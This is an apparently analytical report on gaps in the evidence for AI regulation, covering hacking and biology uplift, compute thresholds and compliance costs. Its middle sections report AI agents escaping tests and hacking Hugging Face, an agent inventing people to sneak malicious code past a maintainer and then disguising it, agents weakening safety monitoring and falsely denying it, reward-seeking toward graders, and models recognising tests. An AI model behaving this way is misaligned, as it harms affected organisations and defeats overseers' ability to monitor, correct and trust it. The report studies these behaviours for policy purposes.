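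Comparing each model only with the latest rival can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases, and a better trial would not fix this. Suppose that every new model makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each release would look almost harmless, but after eight releases the novice's chance of success would have more than doubled. A regulator should therefore also ask for a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

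A limit on open weights may also just delay the danger. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months, and Haigh puts the current gap at 4 to 6 months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, but AISI cautions that earlier progress does not show whether open models will match the large jumps of 2026.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. The Decoder describes the gap as a period when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities for free. A few months may be long enough to fix a lot of software but is probably too short to prepare for a new disease. A limit in one country would achieve little if developers elsewhere published equivalent models, so a regulator considering one needs to know what foreign developers are about to release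 as well as what domestic models can do.

METR's proposal for trials twice a year does not work for models with open weights. It relies on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. A company cannot do this once the weights are public, so the evidence is needed before they are released.

### Evidence still needed

| Question | State of evidence | Regulatory choice it could change | Study that would settle it |
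|---|---|---|---|
| Can leading models break into a hardened network unaided? | Largely answered: yes, in a test without active defenders | Whether disclosure alone is enough for models with this ability | None for current models; repeat the test for each developer's new ones |
| Can they do so from outside, against an alert security team? | Unknown | Approval before release | Zero Energy with an outside start and active defenders, with safeguards on and off |
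| How much real harm from hacking is due to AI? | Attacks are rising, but AI's contribution is unclear | Rules for AI developers, or security duties for network owners | Incident reports that record the tools used, collected in the same way for several years |
| Do current models help novices with dangerous laboratory work? | No significant effect for models from mid-2025; newer models give better advice | Approval before release | A larger trial with current models and a threshold for "large" help fixed in advance |
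| Do they help people with some training? | Little evidence from laboratories | Restricting biology functions to approved users | A laboratory trial with trained participants |
| How much would one more open-weight model add? | One small trial without laboratory work; a gap of 4 to 6 months in hacking | Limits on open weights | Tests before publication against both the best available open model and a fixed baseline |

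## Unknowns about how models behave and whether faults would be noticed

GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network when testers tell it to, but that does not show how often it would break into a system without being asked, or whether anyone would notice. Researchers call what a model can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. In its June progress report, METR (2026) poses the propensity question as "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" It grades incidents by deceptiveness and overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded the limits its user intended.

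A model's propensity to do something is harder to establish than its capability. One success proves that the model can do it, but propensity is how often it does, and that rate may change with the model's instructions, its tools and any signs that someone is watching.

### Rules that depend on behaviour

If a model is dangerous only when people misuse it, a regulator can focus on who gets access and what the model refuses to do. If the model sometimes exceeds its instructions while working for honest users, the regulator may also need to limit which systems the model can reach, including when its developer uses it internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

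The value of halts and outside audits depends more on how well faults are detected. A rule that halts development after a serious fault does nothing if nobody notices the fault. An outside audit adds little if the developer's own monitoring catches almost every fault, but a lot if it doesn't.

An example with invented numbers shows how these unknowns combine. A developer's agents carry out a million tasks a year and attempt something seriously harmful in 1 task in 100,000, or ten attempts a year. Monitors stop nine of them. If the agents' limited abilities mean that only 1 unstopped attempt in 10,000 would end in catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. With a more capable model whose unstopped attempts would end in catastrophe 1 time in 10, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 10, even if the model misbehaves no more often and the monitors work just as well.

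### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low for the company's models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

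Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that it has failed to notice. If such a misaligned model did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

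In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

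This is consistent, because someone can be fairly sure that a model could not cause a catastrophe while having little idea whether it would try. However, METR described its review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not test the models. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

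### Why the conclusion expires

A year earlier, METR had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities when it agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

Such an argument applies only to the models it was made for. Anthropic finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The October review therefore described models that Anthropic had already surpassed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data and covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models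 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A regulator that accepts the argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited should tie that argument to named models and state which new abilities would void it. Once a model has those abilities, the developer would need strong evidence about behaviour or monitoring instead. In the invented example, the more capable model is a thousand times as likely to succeed when it attempts serious harm. To bring the risk back to 1 in 10,000 through better behaviour alone, the developer would have to show that its agents make such attempts in no more than 1 task in 100 million.

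### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^1000. This equals 5% when r is about 0.3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

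For any large number of clean trials n, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Showing that a model attempts serious harm in no more than 1 task in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million clean trials.

Even the 0.3% relies on assumptions that may fail:

- **Independence.** A developer could also reach 1,000 trials by running ten scenarios 100 times each. If the model always acts the same way in a given scenario, the developer has really tested ten cases, and the model might still misbehave in up to 26% of scenarios.
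- **Detection.** If the testers notice only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 0.6%. If they notice a tenth, it rises to 3%.
- **Similar conditions.** The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A thousand short conversations reveal little about an agent that works alone for a weekend.

The same caution applies to a clean record in public use. When METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it counted weeks of public use without a major incident in the model's favour. But in January, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The incident doesn't contradict METR's evidence, which concerned public use, but it shows that a serious fault can stay hidden for months in conditions the evidence doesn't cover.

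When models can recognise tests, it is harder for testers to reproduce the conditions of real use. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

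A model can also pass a test because it has learned to do what the grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a grader (usually another program) scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

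The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other:

1. They wrote realistic articles, papers and textbook passages. These stated that graders reward one style of computer code, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it would absorb the claims as facts.
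3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The difference between the two rates is the "grader gap". If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored everyone's preferences would have a gap near zero. The reversal matters because a model might use a style more often simply after reading a lot about it.

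Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set up a conflict between authorities other than a grader, the gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or completing the task at all costs. This made little difference for the early version. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

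The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained one model to exploit flaws in its grading, and that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of three other models had been trained to please.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run without safety training, so it does not show how strong the tendency is in the models people use. The main lesson for a regulator is that a high honesty score may mean either that a model is honest or that it expects honesty to earn a high score. Further tests with the same grader cannot distinguish between these explanations.

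### Whether monitors would catch a fault

If tests cannot establish how a model will behave, developers must rely more on catching faults as they happen. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. To monitor a model, developers typically have another AI model review its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works.

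Monitoring AI models is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable in AISI's pre-release tests and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so monitors have less to read. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

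These findings concern the chance of noticing a fault, and do not show that faults are becoming more common. But they make a fall in reported faults harder to interpret, because it could mean better behaviour or weaker detection. A regulator can ask developers to plant known faults and report what share their monitors catch. That share would probably overstate how well the monitors catch real faults, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

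### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains that the agents were trying to find out how the test would be graded. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026).

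The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models had internet access because of a configuration error, not because they had broken out, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. In one case, the model stopped once it recognised that it was acting without authorisation, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

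AISI also had an incident while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had deliberately given internet access. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that people took at least several days to detect the behaviour in all these cases, and sometimes weeks or months.

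By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October ABC News reported two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

### What case reports leave out

A single well-documented case shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is, because case reports usually omit the number of uneventful runs. OpenAI's 19 cases would mean a rate of 1 in 1,000 if they came from 19,000 comparable runs, but 1 in 100,000 if they came from 1.9 million.

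Anthropic did publish how many records it searched. It found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search left out the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as severe.

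Even so, 4 in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the opportunity, because the second search was deliberately broad and included many tests unrelated to hacking. A regulator would need to know how many runs offered a similar opportunity and how many cases the reviewing model is likely to miss.

Undetected cases can also make a careless developer look safer than a careful one. Suppose one company catches 90% of its agents' faults and reports nine, while another catches 10% and reports two. The first company probably had about ten faults and the second about 20. A regulator that punished companies according to the number of faults they reported would punish the first company more, and would give both a reason to stop looking for faults.

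### Software faults or something worse

Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as mainly a security problem. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, and that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Anthropic attributed its own incidents to the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI suggested that the agents that weakened its monitoring might have shown "benign" over-persistence, continuing a task after they should have stopped, but it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

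Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is much more alarmed by the same events. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes just makes it cleverer. In Christiano's view, the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

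The sceptical reading fits Anthropic's cases best, since hacking was the point of the exercise and the models had been given false information about where they were. It fits AISI's case less well. There, the access was intentional, and when someone pointed out the malware, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Over-persistence could still explain this, because hiding the malware helped to complete the task. The case reports alone cannot settle the matter, but experiments could:

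| Experiment | Result if the cause is a faulty set-up or over-persistence | Result if the model is reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the incident with the set-up corrected and the limits stated clearly | Misbehaviour largely stops | Misbehaviour continues when breaking the limits would earn a higher score |
| Vary whether the model has reason to think that someone is checking | Little difference | More misbehaviour when nobody seems to be checking |
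| Change what the model believes the grader rewards | Little difference | Behaviour follows the grader |
| Ask the model to report what it did | Mostly accurate reports | Omissions and false denials where the truth would lower its score |

So far the evidence is mixed. The Claude model that stopped itself supports the sceptics, while the o3 study and the false denial to OpenAI support Christiano. Each piece of evidence comes from a single model, training run or incident.

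Some rules make sense whichever reading is right. Developers should isolate their tests properly, monitor them continuously and be able to shut them down fast. Kapoor and Narayanan call for urgent measures to improve control of agents, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. The dispute matters when a government considers slowing or halting development, which Christiano thinks should probably begin now. Better containment may make a halt unnecessary if the cause is poor security, but containment that works on today's models may fail on later ones if reward-seeking grows with training while monitoring weakens. Developers already hold the transcripts of the summer's incidents, so a government considering a halt could ask them to run these experiments before deciding.

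## Unknowns about the pace of progress and the effects of rules

Tests of ability and behaviour measure current models, but a law passed today may not apply until several newer generations are in use. Whether the law suits those models depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime and on how the law affects the companies it covers, which researchers have studied much less than AI itself.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

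AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems took over AI research and development (R&D), because each generation of models would help build the next one faster. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

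OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). That change could raise the average success rate considerably even if the agents had not improved. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing such code, the average would be 52%. If 80% were monitoring, it would be 68%. Agents that finish more tasks also don't speed up progress by the same proportion, since somebody has to decide what is worth trying. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the latest models.

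In October, Google's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this finding. DeepMind's index of model ability had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a real speed-up or no speed-up.

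Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the lab's faster progress. Some of the models he discussed came out after the October report, so his statement and the report's finding could both be true. But the October report included data to support its finding, and Mint reports none for Kavukcuoglu's claim.

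The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, as thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

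Other measurements show less acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes every developer's models. The research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in its tests as of August, according to the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). Epoch AI tests released models, while METR also saw unreleased ones, which may explain part of the difference.

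Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% jump in the pace of progress to April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but the evidence does not yet show that the whole field is moving twice as fast or that it will keep accelerating.

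### Forecasts

Predictions made in 2026 differ by decades. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple model from METR projects that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports later dates from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May. The median superforecaster expected AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2047, and the median expert in 2050, assuming that it happens this century.

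Some of this gap exists because forecasters are answering different questions. AI could automate AI research long before it can do every lawyer's or manager's job. The people who predict the earliest dates have seen the most unreleased work, but their employers profit when others believe progress is fast.

A median date is the wrong figure for a regulator to plan around. In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, but he also saw about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government that heard only the median would not know about the one-in-five chance of upheaval within about two years. It should ask forecasters how likely a given change is to happen before its rule takes effect, or before it could pass another.

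### Which choices depend on pace

How long a transition period (the time between passing a law and applying it) should be depends on the pace of progress. At METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a two-year transition would span four years of progress at the earlier rate. It would span 2.6 years at the low estimate and six at the high estimate. A long transition gives companies time to prepare, but the models the rule was written for may be obsolete by the time it applies.

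When to review a rule also depends on the pace of progress, but legislators may not need to know that pace precisely. Suppose they want to review a rule before the length of task that models can complete has grown tenfold. That growth takes 23 months at METR's old estimate of a doubling every 7 months, and just under 12 at the newer estimate of about 3.5 months given in *METR Time Horizons*. A yearly review is about right at the faster rate and early at the slower one. A review every three years is too late at either rate.

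A third choice is whether to give an agency standing emergency powers, such as the power to suspend a release at short notice. These are valuable when danger might arrive faster than legislators can act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the power has a downside of 1 unit, including the risk that officials misuse it, and that it would prevent 40 units of harm if a dangerous jump came before a new law could pass. The power is then worth having if the chance of such a jump exceeds 2.5%. Erdil's 20% is well above that, despite the late median, so the power would be worth having if the explosion would be dangerous and the power would work.

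Many other choices hardly depend on the pace of progress. Companies should report serious incidents and isolate dangerous tests whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2047. IFP recommends near-term policies that impose little burden, or have clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. A regulator considering only such policies doesn't need to resolve the dispute over forecasts.

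### What compute thresholds assume

The pace of progress matters most to rules that contain a fixed number. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models" and sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

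Compute has real advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a small company knows at once that it is exempt. A model also cannot lower the figure by doing badly on purpose, as it might in a test of ability. But a compute threshold works only if three assumptions hold:

- **Training compute indicates ability, at a steady rate.** If developers learn to get more from each operation, the same number will stand for a more capable model.
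- **Ability depends mainly on training.** AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more compute on a task. Two users of the same model may therefore have tools of different power.
- **Regulators can find out the true figure.** Outsiders have to estimate it unless the developer discloses it.

Developments since 2025 have weakened all three. METR, for example, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

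In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of ability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic must still publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but the law does not require it to publish reports on new models below it. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them might have thought the law covered models that it does not.

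### What two years do to a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute developers needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold each year. The scores come from a single scale that combines many benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

If an ability requires compute C today, then after t years at that rate it requires only C/6^t. After two years this is C/36, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The next table shows how the result changes with the yearly gain. Its last row squares the sixfold gain, as would happen if efficiency began to improve twice as fast.

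| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10^26 today | Time until it falls below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 36 times | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 months |

The sixfold figure is an average over general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster or more slowly. Some new techniques may also work only in large training runs, which would keep the most advanced abilities above the threshold for longer. But even at half the estimated pace, the abilities of models below the threshold would grow considerably in the time it takes to pass a major law.

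How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, they would have to divide the threshold by six each year, and would soon be regulating university laboratories. If they want to cover only the few most capable models at any time, the right threshold depends on how much compute the leading companies use, and Kaplan's statement suggests that 10^26 is already too high.

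Both laws make some allowance for change. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the updates take effect only if legislators adopt them.

A threshold that misses some models can be good enough for a rule that only requires developers to publish a report, since the public just loses some information about each missed model. The same threshold can be inadequate for a rule that requires approval before release, because a missed model could cause a disaster. To find out how many models the threshold misses, a regulator could ask developers for the training compute and test results of every model they release, including those below the threshold. It could then count how many models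 below the threshold have the abilities that worried legislators.

### What rules cost

Estimates of compliance costs exist mostly for rules on particular uses of AI. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission expected compliance with the requirements for "high-risk" uses to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. These forecasts were made before chatbots became popular, and they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a leading general-purpose model.

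More precise cost estimates would probably not change the decision on whether to impose a disclosure duty on the largest developers. SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. If reporting took ten employees at 500,000 dollars each, it would cost 5 million dollars a year, or at most 1% of revenue. The burden of an approval scheme is harder to estimate because most of it would come from delay, and a delay holds back more improvements when progress is faster. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, a three-month wait holds back as much improvement as a six-month wait used to.

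Rules that cover thousands of small companies can do more damage. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied the EU's 2018 data protection law and found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. The study is a reason to be cautious about broad rules, but it is much less relevant to laws aimed at a few giant developers.

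### Whether companies move away

Opponents of AI rules often warn that companies will leave. Threats and individual cases support this, but there is hardly any systematic evidence. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its complaint was largely about data protection law.

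Meta's decision also shows why "relocation" is too narrow a term. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so a company can't avoid it by moving its offices but can by keeping a product out of Europe. When a company withholds a model this way, Europeans lose access and the model's risks to the rest of the world are unchanged. A regulator could measure this by recording when each major model reaches each country and comparing the delays before and after a rule takes effect. It would have to allow for other causes of delay, such as translation work or a shortage of computing capacity.

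### Enforcement and conduct

Some of the clearest evidence on enforcement comes from hiring. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools.

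The city reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. A rule can therefore appear to work only because nobody is checking carefully. An AI agency that relied on developers to decide which of their models were covered might have the same problem.

Companies do not reliably keep voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public record of meeting commitments to the US government. The average score was about half of the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The scores partly measure openness, because a company could be protecting its weights without disclosing it.

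Even a detailed company report may give readers the wrong impression, and counting published reports would not reveal this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

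Showing that a law changed developers' conduct is harder still. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the fact that they have frameworks now is weak evidence of the law's influence. A better test is to compare a developer's reports on models just above and just below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The legal duty is probably shaping the reports if they are noticeably thinner below the threshold, and probably isn't if they are equally thorough. This comparison requires developers to disclose their compute figures, which most keep secret.

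### Evidence about the remedy

People who call for more evidence before regulating AI usually mean evidence about harm. OpenAI wants governments to require companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. IFP makes 23 recommendations on subjects including transparency, government expertise and verification technology, but none primarily calls for studying whether existing AI rules change what companies do.

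The invented biology example shows how much this neglect can matter. There, the testing and disclosure duty would cut the loss from 100 to 60 if AI helped novices a lot. Suppose that nobody knows how well the duty works, and that the remaining loss is equally likely to be 30 or 90. The average is still 60, so the duty remains the best choice today, with an expected loss of 14.4. If the government learned that the duty worked well, it would keep it and expect to lose 8.4. If it learned that the duty worked badly, it would switch to approval and expect to lose 16 instead of 20.4. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore be worth 2.2 units, compared with 6.0 for the study of the danger itself.

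Evidence about a remedy may also stay valid longer than evidence about a model. For example, a finding that companies ignore disclosure duties unless somebody checks would probably still hold for the next generation of models.

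## Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

A government can ask developers to share the evidence they hold, but a company that volunteers bad news may suffer for it while its rivals stay silent. An evidence-producing rule addresses this by making disclosure a legal duty. It requires steps such as testing, publication or incident reporting, mainly to reveal information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a law of this kind, meant to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies.

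### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People in the AI debate disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it adopts a rule, though few oppose evidence-based policy. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest developers' models.

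In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that requiring too much evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce it. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. And a clean safety record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

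Their other argument is historical. Industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science to cast doubt on the risks, then said that there was too little evidence to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, arguing against climate action, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both quotations beside one from a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also complain that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 essay had company ties that it did not disclose. (A 2025 article by Bommasani's group does list such ties.)

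These precedents show that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it always is. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing findings. Decisive findings about loss of control of AI may not exist anywhere. The comparison works best where a company has results that outsiders cannot see, such as fossil-fuel companies' internal forecasts of severe harm from climate change. One way to judge a person's call for more evidence is to ask whether they would support a duty to produce it.

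### Process and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, which might ban something harmless, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which would improve understanding and usually costs much less. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments and documenting how to shut a model down.

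They also think documentation duties would correct a bad incentive. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers because an opponent could use the documents in court, so a developer may be legally safer if it keeps no record of a problem. If every developer must keep records, none gains an advantage by avoiding them.

Bommasani's group agrees with much of this, and two of its members, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later worked on the Carnegie report with Ziosi. In 2025 the group argued that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. It called for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. It also cited tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which industry had misused uncertainty. Both camps would therefore accept a disclosure duty on modest evidence but want stronger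 evidence before a ban.

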